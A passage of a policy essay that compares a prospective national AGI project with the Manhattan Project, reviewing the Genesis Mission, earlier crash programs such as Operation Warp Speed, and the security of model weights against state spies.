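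The politics went differently from Aschenbrenner's forecast. As of May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, no coalition of democracies had formed, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for a national AGI project. The government had instead loosened export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut. Aschenbrenner had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates, but a huge AI data center is now under construction there with the US government's approval.

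Aschenbrenner's defense-contractor model has held up somewhat better. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and Claude was the first AI model authorized for classified networks. But he assumed that labs would join a national effort more or less willingly, and Anthropic's later dispute with the Pentagon is evidence against that. President Trump also said in June 2026 that he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*).

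The forecast has not failed yet, since its window runs through 2028. It is also hard to test, because "some form of government AGI project" could cover anything from a contract to a secret laboratory. The merger, the secure site and the trillions from Congress are more specific predictions, and none has come true.

Aschenbrenner now expects AI to advance faster than he did in 2024. In a letter to investors in his hedge fund, he predicted "full-on superintelligence in 2028" (Dina 2026, *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'*). The fund is betting on Anthropic, so he has a financial interest in a company that a national project might absorb. In the essay, he wrote that the government would badly need a couple of years before the intelligence explosion to secure the labs, prepare officials and build a working merged lab. On his new timetable, that work should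 already have started, but no government official is in charge of a frontier lab's research.

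## How closely does the Genesis Mission follow the Manhattan Project?

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, by signing the White House's *Executive Order 14363* (2025), which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs this civilian program, which uses AI to speed up scientific research. The order sets no goal of building AGI and never mentions the term. The department has its own reasons to like the comparison, since it descends from the Manhattan Project through the Atomic Energy Commission and still owns Los Alamos and the laboratory at Oak Ridge.

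### What the order set up

The order requires the secretary of energy to build the American Science and Security Platform, a shared computing system for researchers. The platform combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with cloud services, federal scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. It also offers AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. A chemist looking for a molecule that pulls rare-earth metals out of ore, for example, could have a model propose candidates, simulate the best ones on a supercomputer and send a few to a robotic laboratory. The results would then improve the model.

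The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in six priority fields:

- advanced manufacturing
- biotechnology
- critical materials
- nuclear fission and fusion
- quantum information science
- semiconductors and microelectronics

The secretary also had 90 days to identify available computers, 120 days to choose the first datasets and models, and 240 days to review the laboratories' robotic facilities. The department had 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge. It published a list of 26 challenges in February 2026 (Zhang, 2026) and has since expanded it to 33.

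The order divides authority between two officials. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership", which means coordinating the agencies, issuing guidance and reviewing the list of challenges. Energy Secretary Chris Wright carries out the mission within his department and may choose a political appointee to run it from day to day. Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, is the mission's director. The Senate confirmed Wright and Gil to their posts at the department, and Senate confirmation is the one specific check that Aschenbrenner proposed for an AGI project. None of the three has anything like Groves's power over his contractors. Other agencies take part only as far as their own missions and budgets allow.

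The security rules are strict in tone but leave most of the details to Wright. He must run the platform under federal standards for classified information, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside partners must also comply with privacy and export-control rules. The order requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for anyone seeking access, but it doesn't specify what the vetting should involve. It also directs officials to bring students and research fellows into the national laboratories and to look for ways to work with scientists abroad, very little of which Groves would have allowed.

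The Genesis Mission has no rules on testing models for dangerous abilities or on who could halt a training run. This omission matters little for a model that predicts protein shapes, but it would be serious in a program to train the most capable general-purpose models.

Wright must report to the president each year, through the science adviser and the budget director, on the platform's condition, its scientific results, its partnerships with companies and any further authority it needs. The order requires no report to Congress, whereas the 1946 Atomic Energy Act required the AEC to keep a congressional committee "fully and currently informed". Congress can still hold hearings, and Gil testified about Genesis before the House Science Committee in December 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

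The order also provides no money, because only Congress can appropriate it. It makes the mission "subject to the availability of appropriations", and officials gave no cost estimate at the launch, according to Axios' *Trump orders wide-ranging "Genesis Mission" to boost AI research* (2025). A later president could revoke the order without Congress. Gil therefore wants Congress to write the mission into law with votes from both parties, as he told Axios in *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026).

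The only models the order calls for are "domain-specific", meaning that they serve a particular science. The introduction's promise of "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization" might suggest a broader ambition, and computers that can train large scientific models could train general ones too. But the order leaves out what the USCC had requested a year earlier, including a race to AGI, a DX rating and multiyear contracts for AI companies.

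Genesis is therefore not a national AGI project, though an administration that wanted one could build on it. The Energy Department, which Harris and Harris thought would most likely supervise a superintelligence project, now has working agreements with frontier labs, a shared computing platform and rules for admitting outsiders.

### From "Manhattan Project 2" to "Super Intelligence"

Wright compared AI in general to the Manhattan Project nine months before the Genesis order. On a visit to Oak Ridge in February 2025, he said that the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2" and had to win the race, as it had won the first one.

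The Genesis Mission order invokes the Manhattan Project, but the accompanying White House announcement, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), describes the mission as "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program", which a civilian agency ran in public. Administration officials who cite both programs probably have their size and national purpose in mind rather than their chains of command.

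In September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. He had first offered his social media followers a choice between that and "superior intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order gives the new term the definition of AI already in federal law. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people, such as an email spam filter. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new definition to Congress.

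The Energy Department uses "superintelligence" in this broad sense, for work that does not involve superintelligence as usually understood. In July 2026 it described the Genesis projects as "AI-enabled scientific workflows". By October, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) described the same program as advancing "Super Intelligence (SI) for science". One of the new projects will expand a database of RNA structures for training "SI models" that could help researchers engineer hardier crops. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that half of the 12 larger projects in that announcement still had "AI" in their listings.

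The wording could still alarm other governments. A White House website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is "in a race for Super Intelligence" and presents Genesis as its flagship program for science. A Chinese official could easily read that as a declared national project to build superintelligence. If Katzke and Futerman are right that belief in such a race makes war more likely, the White House would be unwise to give that impression unintentionally.

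### The first year

The Department of Energy began in December 2025 by announcing $320 million for AI projects in science, most of it for its own national laboratories. In March 2026 it opened a $293 million competition, which drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. According to the department's *FACT SHEET* (2026), that was twice the response to any comparable competition it had held.

On July 22 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects, fewer than 6% of the submissions. *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 168 projects led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits. The largest is a three-year, $60 million project to design and run nuclear plants more cheaply and safely. Selection only opened negotiations, and the department reserved the right to cancel them for any reason.

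In October the department added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones. It puts the total at 297 projects, although its own figures add up to 296. The new projects include software to map underground reservoirs for geothermal energy and a digital copy of an experimental fusion machine, which engineers can use to practice running the real one.

Genesis spreads its money much more widely than the Manhattan Project did. Groves also backed several methods at once, but all of them were meant to produce the bomb. The failure of a Genesis project on geothermal energy would not affect the one on RNA, and no one person needs to direct both.

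Companies take part by agreement. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *White House Orders AI for Science*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the plan as a joint effort by government researchers and companies to train models on federal data. The department then set up a consortium for its partners, and the consortium's membership grew from about 40 organizations in July to about 70 in November.

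The companies mostly contribute computing time and access to their models rather than cash. According to the American Institute of Physics, Google, for example, promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models. The consortium's contributions came to more than $800 million in July and $2.5 billion by November. If these figures use list prices, they overstate what the companies are giving up, because supplying a token costs a company less than it charges.

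No company has to contribute to the Genesis Mission, and the executive order gives the Department of Energy no authority over the models a lab builds for other customers. Anthropic signed its agreement voluntarily, about two months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against it. A frontier lab that gives scientists access to its model through Genesis still sells that model to other customers. By contrast, after DuPont joined the Manhattan Project, it worked to General Leslie Groves's schedule on a product that only the government could buy.

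For the first year, the department mostly reports activity, such as projects, partners and machines. It brought a supercomputer called Lux into operation at Oak Ridge in less than a year, which is fast for a government computer. Scientific results will take longer, since most of the research teams were chosen in July or later. The mission's success will also be much harder to judge than that of the Manhattan Project, which Groves could test by detonating a bomb in the New Mexico desert. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, and scientists have no agreed way to measure either.

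### Gil's case to Congress

The White House asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in fiscal year 2027. Both chambers rejected the request, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). In November the Senate Appropriations Committee released a draft that would allow about $468 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. That is roughly 40% of the request, though the two figures cover somewhat different things. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November, and a stopgap law was funding the department at the previous year's level until December 11.

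Gil told Wilkinson that a lack of funding was limiting the mission's impact. He described Genesis as a decade-long effort that could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He called Congress his top priority and said he had spent months briefing members of both parties, giving demonstrations and helping committees with technical questions. Gil has to persuade members who already know what the program is for and can refuse to fund it, whereas in 1945 Patterson and Groves tried to tell Representative Engel just enough to keep him quiet.

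Other agencies have committed more than $5 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. The Defense Department was "on track" in July to commit more than $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion after that. Agencies can count AI research that they would have funded anyway, so it is hard to know how much of the $5 billion is new.

Some scientists suspect that Genesis is growing at the expense of other research. In November, Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, asked Gil about concerns over the rest of the department's science budget, and he disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The suspicion is understandable, because the Genesis order provides no money, so the department has to use funds that Congress has already approved. According to AIP, more than $250 million for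 the July awards came from the department's own budget. That money can't be spent on anything else, but this doesn't prove that officials took it from research they had already promised to fund.

The Energy Sciences Coalition, which represents scientists at universities, companies and national laboratories, apparently wants Genesis to succeed, provided that Congress pays for it with additional money. In September the coalition asked the administration to request at least $10 billion for the department's Office of Science (Energy Sciences Coalition, 2026). Its top recommendation was more money for core disciplines such as physics, yet it asked for a larger increase for national missions, including Genesis ($600 million), than for basic research ($400 million).

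All these sums are small by the standards of the Manhattan Project. The full $1.2 billion request would have been about 1% of the annual cost of a program that took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. It would also have been a tiny fraction of what the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026.

### The two programs compared

| | Manhattan Project | Genesis Mission |
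|---|---|---|
| Head | Groves, an Army general | Gil, a civilian, under Wright and with guidance from Kratsios |
| Legal basis | Roosevelt's approval; no law of its own | An executive order; no law of its own |
| Funding | About $2.2 billion through 1946, much of it under vague budget headings | Agencies' existing budgets, plus $2.5 billion in computing and other help from partners |
| Secrecy | Purpose hidden from the public and most workers | Public program; vetting and classification rules for the platform |
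| Workforce | About 130,000 at its peak, mostly building and running plants | Research teams at 369 institutions |
| Product | Atomic bombs | A computing platform, scientific AI models and research results |
| Role of Congress | Voted the money, mostly without knowing what it was for | Holds open hearings; rejected the $1.2 billion request |
| Role of companies | Built and ran plants on Groves's schedule | Volunteer computing and models, and lead some projects |

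Military direction, one of the three wartime features, is absent from the Genesis Mission. Civilians run the mission, and the Defense Department supplies money and research problems. Some of the work does serve the military. The participating laboratories include those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

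The Genesis Mission also mostly lacks the Manhattan Project's compartmented secrecy. The department publishes the names of projects and the institutions that lead them, and the order encourages agencies to share data they used to keep separate. However, the platform can hold classified data, and the public could not easily tell how much of the work had become secret.

The president has command of the Genesis Mission, but in a weaker form than he had over the Manhattan Project in wartime. Trump created the mission without a vote in Congress, his science adviser leads it, and the required annual report goes to the president. Each year the secretary must also update the list of challenges to match the administration's priorities. But the order gives the president no power to tell a frontier lab what to train or release, and Congress has refused him the money he asked for.

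Congress has less power over information than over money. In October 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, was still demanding overdue answers from Wright about research awards his department had terminated, according to the committee Democrats' *Lofgren Demands Answers to Overdue Oversight Requests Regarding DOE Award Terminations* (2026). The dispute was not about Genesis, but it involved the same department, and nothing in the Genesis order would give Lofgren a stronger claim to answers.

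The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, takes a mostly favorable view of the program. Its paper *The Genesis Mission* praises the program's clear statement of purpose and calls it a "high-conviction bet" that AI can speed up research. The paper also describes the program as a bet on the government's ability to coordinate, but is unsure how officials will choose later challenges. Genesis lends some support to the second bet because it brought agencies, universities and rival companies into one program within a year, without a general in charge or a secret budget.

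Critics doubt that the administration means what it says about science, which would make the wartime comparison mostly advertising. Scientific American pointed out at the launch that Trump was invoking the Manhattan Project without setting a budget, after federal agencies had made deep cuts to research grants. Others told Axios that the administration's research goals were hard to reconcile with cuts at the science agencies.

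The critics are right about the scale. Roosevelt gave Groves whatever money he needed to build the bomb, and nobody has offered Gil anything similar. But Genesis is easier to hold to account than the wartime project was, partly because it is small and depends on yearly votes in Congress. It has also avoided the hardest question about a national AGI project, which is who should control the most capable models. For now, the companies that supply those models to Genesis decide how to build them and when to release them.

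## How have earlier calls for a new Manhattan Project turned out?

Presidents and members of Congress were promising new Manhattan Projects long before the Genesis Mission. Most of the resulting programs had the name and some of the urgency, but their leaders had few of the powers that Groves had, and the programs fell well short of their goals. The clearest success was the Covid vaccine program of 2020, which dropped the name before its launch but had a general in charge of logistics.

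### The war on cancer

In January 1971 President Richard Nixon called for turning the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon" against cancer. The aim was to eradicate the disease, according to *Mission Possible?*, a retrospective by the cancer hospital Memorial Sloan Kettering. Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million, which raised the program's budget to $337.5 million a year. That was about 0.03% of GDP, less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year.

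The comparison influenced the program's organization as well as the speeches. Some members of Congress wanted a separate cancer agency, but the administration decided to work through the National Institutes of Health, as the N.Z. Press Association reported in *U.S. campaign to conquer cancer*. In *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program*, Nixon (1971) argued that efficient management had helped to split the atom and reach the moon, so he wanted the program's director to answer directly to him. The National Cancer Act, which he signed that December, let the president appoint the director of the National Cancer Institute and receive its budget directly. A three-member panel and a 23-member advisory board would also report to him. In *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971*, Nixon (1971) wrote that the president could now take "personal command" of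 the federal effort.

Presidential command could not make up for missing knowledge. Physicists in 1942 understood fission well enough to name the two materials that could make a bomb, but in 1971 nobody knew what caused most cancers, so nobody could list the steps to a cure. Nixon had warned that May that medical research was "a notoriously unpredictable enterprise". The American cancer death rate kept rising until 1991. It has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke and partly because doctors find and treat cancers better. The National Cancer Institute's *Fifty Years of the National Cancer Act* credits the law with laying the foundations of large-scale cancer research. That achievement took decades, and ordinary research funding might have produced it without any comparison to the bomb.

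### Energy independence

Nixon tried again in November 1973, after Arab oil producers had cut off shipments to the United States. In a televised speech, *Address given by Richard Nixon (7 November 1973)*, he promised that the country would be able to meet its own energy needs by 1980. He called the effort Project Independence and launched it "in the spirit of Apollo, with the determination of the Manhattan Project". He said he had ordered funding "far in excess" of what the bomb had cost. The five-year, $10 billion research program he had already announced did exceed the Manhattan Project's budget, even after adjusting for inflation.

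Nixon had political reasons to make a grand promise. Congress overrode his veto of the War Powers Resolution the day of the speech, which he ended by refusing to resign over Watergate. The Knowledge Problem blog post *In the Spirit of Apollo, with the Determination of the Manhattan Project* argues that he found the energy crisis politically useful.

Nixon also asked for a new agency to give the effort "unified direction". In 1974 Congress folded the AEC into an Energy Research and Development Administration, which inherited the Manhattan Project's facilities and became part of the Department of Energy three years later. But nobody in the agency had Groves's authority over contractors, and the agency could not make utilities or drivers use what its researchers developed.

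Stine compared federal energy research with the two programs Nixon had invoked. Her dollar figures are in 2008 prices:

| Program | Total cost | Average per year | Peak share of federal spending | Peak share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy research, 1975–1980 | $40 billion | $7 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |
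| Energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

People who want a new Manhattan Project for energy often point to the last column. But in the late 1970s energy research received as much money per year as Apollo had, and far more than the bomb project, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. Stine puts more weight on goals and customers. Energy research had to produce a variety of fuels, at prices customers would pay, without harming the environment. These goals often conflicted. Making liquid fuel from coal, for example, would reduce oil imports but cost more and pollute more.

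Project Independence missed its target. Denzer (2016), in *Nixon's Energy Policy*, quotes a 370% rise in oil imports between Nixon's first year in office and 1977. That figure exaggerates the failure because the period begins more than four years before the promise. But in 1980 the country still imported more than 6 million barrels a day, about as much as in 1973.

President Jimmy Carter narrowed the goal after the Iranian Revolution set off a second oil crisis. In 1979 the White House proposed an independent corporation to invest in synthetic fuels, such as oil and gas made from coal. The House approved the bill 317–93 in June 1980. The new Synthetic Fuels Corporation could offer companies loans and price guarantees. Congress set a target of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987, with about $20 billion to start and up to $88 billion eventually.

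The administration's preferred comparison this time was the wartime synthetic rubber program. The Heritage Foundation's *The Carter Energy Plan* objected that wartime America had lost its only supplies of natural rubber and had no domestic rubber industry for the program to compete with. This was a good objection. Chemists knew how to make fuel from coal, as Germany had during the war, but the League of Conservation Voters' *1980 Scorecard Vote* (1980) put the cost at $50 a barrel or more. Oil fell below $15 a barrel in 1986, and the corporation closed that year. Stine also mentions environmental problems, administrative trouble and the Reagan administration's lack of support. The corporation had a defined product and known science, but its customers could buy the same thing for less elsewhere.

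Other proposals never got that far. In January 2009 a member of the House introduced a bill called the New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence. It had seven technical goals, from cheaper alternative vehicles to nuclear fusion, and relied on a summit, a commission, grants and cash prizes. The name was only rhetoric, because the bill did not aim for a single product or give a director power over the work. That June the House voted 172–256 against substituting it for a major climate bill. Some members who voted no may have wanted the climate bill more than they disliked the research.

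Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* applied the point about customers to climate policy in 2010. Unlike the bomb or the moon landing, a program to replace fossil fuels would succeed only if a great many people and companies adopted its products.

### Operation Warp Speed

In April 2020 two health officials, Robert Kadlec and Peter Marks, drew up a plan to produce a Covid vaccine by the end of the year. Nocera and McLean (2023) report that Kadlec, an amateur military historian, wanted to call it MP2, for Manhattan Project Two. Marks, a Star Trek fan, preferred Warp Speed. They and their boss, Health Secretary Alex Azar, agreed that they didn't want the plan associated with the Manhattan Project.

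The comparison to the Manhattan Project helped Operation Warp Speed, the U.S. program to speed up COVID-19 vaccine development. *The U.S. has a new plan to fast-track a COVID-19 vaccine* (Jacobs and Armstrong, 2020) described a "Manhattan Project-style effort" while senior officials were still attacking the plan in private. According to Nocera and McLean, the publicity made the program virtually impossible to cancel. President Trump announced it in May as the biggest endeavor of its kind since the Manhattan Project, according to The Daily Signal's *‘Operation Warp Speed’ Seeks COVID-19 Vaccine by January*.

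The planners also copied part of the wartime structure. Azar and Kadlec went to the Pentagon to look for a counterpart to Leslie Groves and found General Gustave Perna, an Army logistics expert. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GSK, took charge of the science, much as Oppenheimer had. But neither man commanded the drug companies, which negotiated their own deals. The Wall Street Journal's *Why Operation Warp Speed Worked* argues that the leaders' real model was the broader mobilization of American industry in the Second World War.

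Arthur Levinson, a former head of the biotech company Genentech, told Azar that the problem was execution and manufacturing, not discovery. Companies knew several ways to make a vaccine but did not want to build factories for a product that might fail. They also had reason to distrust governments. GSK had put its other vaccine work aside to rush out an Ebola vaccine in 2014, but officials lost interest once the outbreak subsided.

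Warp Speed took over much of that risk by ordering doses in advance. Pfizer did not want the government involved in its research, but it agreed to sell it 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if its vaccine worked. The program backed several types of vaccine in case one failed, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits programs for Congress. Army officers worked inside the factories, and the government used Defense Production Act ratings to speed up deliveries of supplies.

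The first American authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine came on December 11, 2020, less than seven months after Operation Warp Speed was launched. The previous record for developing a vaccine was more than four years, for mumps. Hall and Packard (2022), in *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group*, call the program a "Twenty-first Century Manhattan Project" and cite an estimate that its vaccines and treatments had prevented 1.1 million American deaths by November 2021. Both men helped run the program, so their praise is unsurprising, but the delivery figures support it. The government had acquired enough doses by September 2021 to vaccinate 373 million people, according to GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022).

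Operation Warp Speed missed Trump's original target of 300 million doses by January 2021. It also doesn't deserve all the credit for how fast the science moved, since Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine nine days before the United States did. Nocera and McLean think some companies would have succeeded without the government, but probably years later.

Warp Speed is also the best evidence that a crash program can work without wartime secrecy. It had no appropriation of its own at first, so its leaders took $10 billion from a pandemic relief law in which the Treasury secretary had left spare money for such purposes, much as the War Department used "Expediting Production" to pay for the bomb. But Warp Speed's purpose was public, and Hall and Packard say it gave Congress and GAO unredacted contracts when they asked. This openness did not guarantee public trust. Perna called the program's communication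 strategy ineffective, and the speed of the work made some people more reluctant to take the vaccine.

### Conditions for a crash program

The bomb project and Warp Speed had several advantages that the other programs lacked:

| Program | One defined product | Known science | Government as buyer | Tolerance of waste | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High | None set |
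| War on cancer | No | No | No | High | None |
| Project Independence | No | Partly | No | Moderate | 1980, missed |
| Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Yes | Yes | No | Low once oil was cheap | Closed early |
| Operation Warp Speed | Yes | Mostly | Yes | High | December 31, 2021 |

The Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed both succeeded, and both deliberately accepted waste. Groves built rival plants, and Warp Speed paid companies to manufacture vaccines that might never be used. Of the six vaccines it supported, only three were available to Americans by January 2022. In an emergency, paying for all six was better than waiting to find out which were best.

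An end date seems to matter more for accountability than for speed. The Manhattan Project had no end date, and the AEC kept making bombs after it. The departments running Warp Speed agreed in April 2021 to dissolve it by the end of that year, and they did, but GAO found that the health department had no strategy for meeting the resulting staffing needs.

These cases are weak evidence for a general rule. There are only a few, and people remember them because they succeeded spectacularly, failed expensively or came from a president. The 2009 energy bill is on record partly because it reached a vote, and there must be many calls for a new Manhattan Project that nobody followed up. Gross and Sampat (2022) find a similar bias in how people remember the war, with people often citing the Manhattan Project rather than Bush's Office of Scientific Research and Development, which started it along with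 dozens of other programs.

Both successes also came during emergencies, when Congress would pay almost anything, so the effect of good organization is hard to separate from that of fear. "Success" here means only that the program delivered its product, so the sample provides little evidence about whether a crash program can safely build something its makers may be unable to control.

### Is AGI a crash program away?

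*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) proposes ways to tell when enough funding could produce AGI within a few years. The argument depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily researchers can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts were. By 1942 scientists did know, and Groves could assign each part to a different team. Levin and Maas call this stage the "runway".

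The 2020 paper "Roadmap to a Roadmap" describes three possibilities for AI. The field might not yet have reached the "runway", the stage at which extra money could speed up the arrival of AGI. It might already have reached it without governments realizing. Or there might be no runway, if AGI depended on one last idea that extra money could not hurry. The paper treats the first possibility as the most likely, because no lab then had even a multibillion-dollar annual budget and almost none of the leading researchers claimed to have a full engineering plan.

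Most of the six signs they suggested watching have changed since 2020:

- **Behavior of labs and governments.** Levin and Maas put a Manhattan-scale effort at about $80 billion a year and thought it effectively beyond private means. A forecast from late 2025, which Luong cites, already had Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone spending more than $400 billion the next year.
- **Need for capital.** Much of the recent progress has come from buying more chips, which is easier than finding more brilliant scientists.
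- **Parallel work.** Several frontier labs are trying different approaches, so one lab's failure would not stop the field.
- **Speed of feedback.** Developers can test a new model on thousands of problems in days, though training it takes much longer.
- **Predictable returns.** Researchers can estimate how much more computing power will improve a model, but not how much would produce AGI.
- **A list of sub-problems.** No lab has published a complete list of the problems that remain.

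On this evidence, a large enough project could probably build AGI without a new fundamental idea. The labs could be wrong about what AGI requires, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was in the 1980s. It spent about $100 million a year for a decade on what Levin and Maas describe as an early attempt at AGI, with only a primitive understanding of what that would take. The labs have much better evidence, since their models outperform experts on many difficult tests. But AGI may still depend on an idea nobody has had, and nobody can rule that out until someone builds it.

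If AI is ready for a Manhattan-style project, companies reached that point before the government did. A federal program that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project, about $120 billion a year, would add less than a third to the spending forecast for four companies. Federal money created a new industry in 1942, but a national AGI project would mostly change who controlled an existing one, unless it also removed obstacles that companies cannot, such as power shortages or weak defenses against spies.

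AGI meets the other conditions unevenly. It has neither an agreed test nor a single buyer. Officials could choose a narrower goal, such as a model that can replace the best AI researchers, but the program's director would have a strong incentive to neglect anything outside it. The government could become the sole buyer only by taking the most capable models off the market. Investors already tolerate enormous waste, though they expect a profit eventually.

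The science of building AGI is also further along than the science of controlling it. Labs know how to make models more capable by adding chips and data, but they have no comparable method for ensuring that a system smarter than its developers does what they want. In Levin and Maas's terms, control may still have a small surface area. If so, extra money would speed up capabilities more than safety, unless the project's director could hold back training until the safety work caught up.

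Levin and Maas also worried about how governments would behave once they believed that a crash program could produce AGI. Officials would assume that a rival could run one too, and might start before they were sure of the science. They would also have less reason to share research or cooperate with other countries.

Congress could easily write a closing date for the project into law, but the date would be hard to apply. Operation Warp Speed could disband once Americans had enough vaccine, whereas a project that reached AGI would still have the model weights and could go straight on to building superintelligence. Congress would need to decide beforehand which agency would take custody of the weights and whether it could continue the work.

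## What would secrecy do to a national AGI project?

The strongest reason to run a national AGI project in secret is to stop foreign spies from stealing its model weights. A thief would avoid almost all of the development cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief could also use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

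RAND describes five levels of security. The highest, SL5, could plausibly stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought that measures from the third level would be enough against any attacker. Others doubted that any defense could seriously hinder a leading state's best effort, so even government help might not be enough.

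Security specialists, including staff from the frontier labs, have since started planning for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for labs that want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and it leaves open whether a private company can vet its employees well enough. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Security Priorities* that hostile states pose threats no company can handle alone, and they want the government to share classified intelligence with the labs and help pay for protection. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to labs, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations.

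The government could provide this help without taking over the labs. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the standard. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, suggests that officials could provide or require strong security at several competing projects. A single project would have fewer systems to defend, but it might attract earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought found it unclear whether merging the labs would make theft less likely overall.

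### Sites, staff and publications

In the draft standard, the most sensitive work happens on a network with no outside connection. The rooms that hold the weights also have a physical limit on how fast data can leave, in case every other defense fails. At one megabit per second, for example, a thief would need about six months to copy a two-terabyte file. The buildings follow many of the rules for SCIFs, including shielding against electronic eavesdropping.

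Staff fall into five tiers, and all fill out a disclosure form modeled on the one for government clearances. People in the third tier must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those in the fourth must also give notice of travel, and those in the fifth must also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. Only people in the fifth tier may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Los Alamos was stricter in some ways. Until the fall of 1944, its staff could not leave the local area or see outside acquaintances except on laboratory business or in a personal emergency.

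Protecting the weights would require few limits on publication, since research papers do not contain them, but protecting the methods used to train a model would require many. In a later study, RAND calls such insights "far harder to contain" than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A project that wanted to keep its methods from China would have to review papers, restrict conference talks and limit where departing researchers could work. It would also be tempted to bring back compartmentation so that few employees knew the whole training process.

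### Spies in the bomb project

The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from most of Congress and the press, but Soviet intelligence had at least three sources inside it. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British mission, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave the Soviets a detailed description of it. American officials had relied on Britain's judgment that he was safe. Theodore Hall, who joined the laboratory at 18, approached Soviet agents on his own initiative in 1944. The US Army assigned one of its soldiers, George Koval, an Iowa-born agent of Soviet military intelligence, to Oak Ridge and then to a plant in Dayton, Ohio, that made material for the bomb's trigger.

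Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet program, was assessing stolen information about the plutonium bomb's design by early April 1945, before Truman got his full briefing on April 25. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. It could not save them more time because they still had to build reactors and make plutonium, whereas stolen model weights are ready to use.

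Fuchs and Hall both worked at Los Alamos, where Groves had let Oppenheimer relax the rules on compartmentation, and stricter rules might have limited what they could pass on. But Fuchs could hardly have done his job without understanding the bomb's design, and Koval's job monitoring radiation let him enter buildings closed to most employees. An AGI project would have the same difficulty with its safety staff, who would need to know a lot about how a model works to judge whether it is dangerous.

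People also get around inconvenient rules. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Richard Feynman recalls that after the war the laboratory kept its documents in a guarded vault. A colleague who was tired of walking there kept copies of all of them in nine filing cabinets in his own offices. Feynman, whose hobby was opening safes, guessed the combination from the digits of the mathematical constant *e*, and it opened all nine. He liked a good story, but RAND warns of a similar weakness in AI security, where thieves can still steal a well-protected model if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

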